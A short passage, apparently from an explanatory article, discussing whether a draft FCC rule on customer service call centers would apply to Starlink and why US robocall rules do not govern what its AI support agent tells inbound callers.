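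It is also unclear whether the proposal would cover Starlink. The FCC's draft (2026) names telephone, mobile, internet telephony, cable television and satellite television providers and their affiliates, but not satellite internet providers. The last round of public comments was due by 22 June, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Public Notice Announcing Comment Dates for Customer Service Call Centers* (2026). The proposal isn't binding unless the FCC adopts final rules.

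Separate American rules govern robocalls, which are calls a company places using an automated or recorded voice. Those rules don't cover what the agent must tell people who call Starlink, because the customer places the call. They could apply if the AI called customers back, but the callbacks Rivera describes come from human agents.
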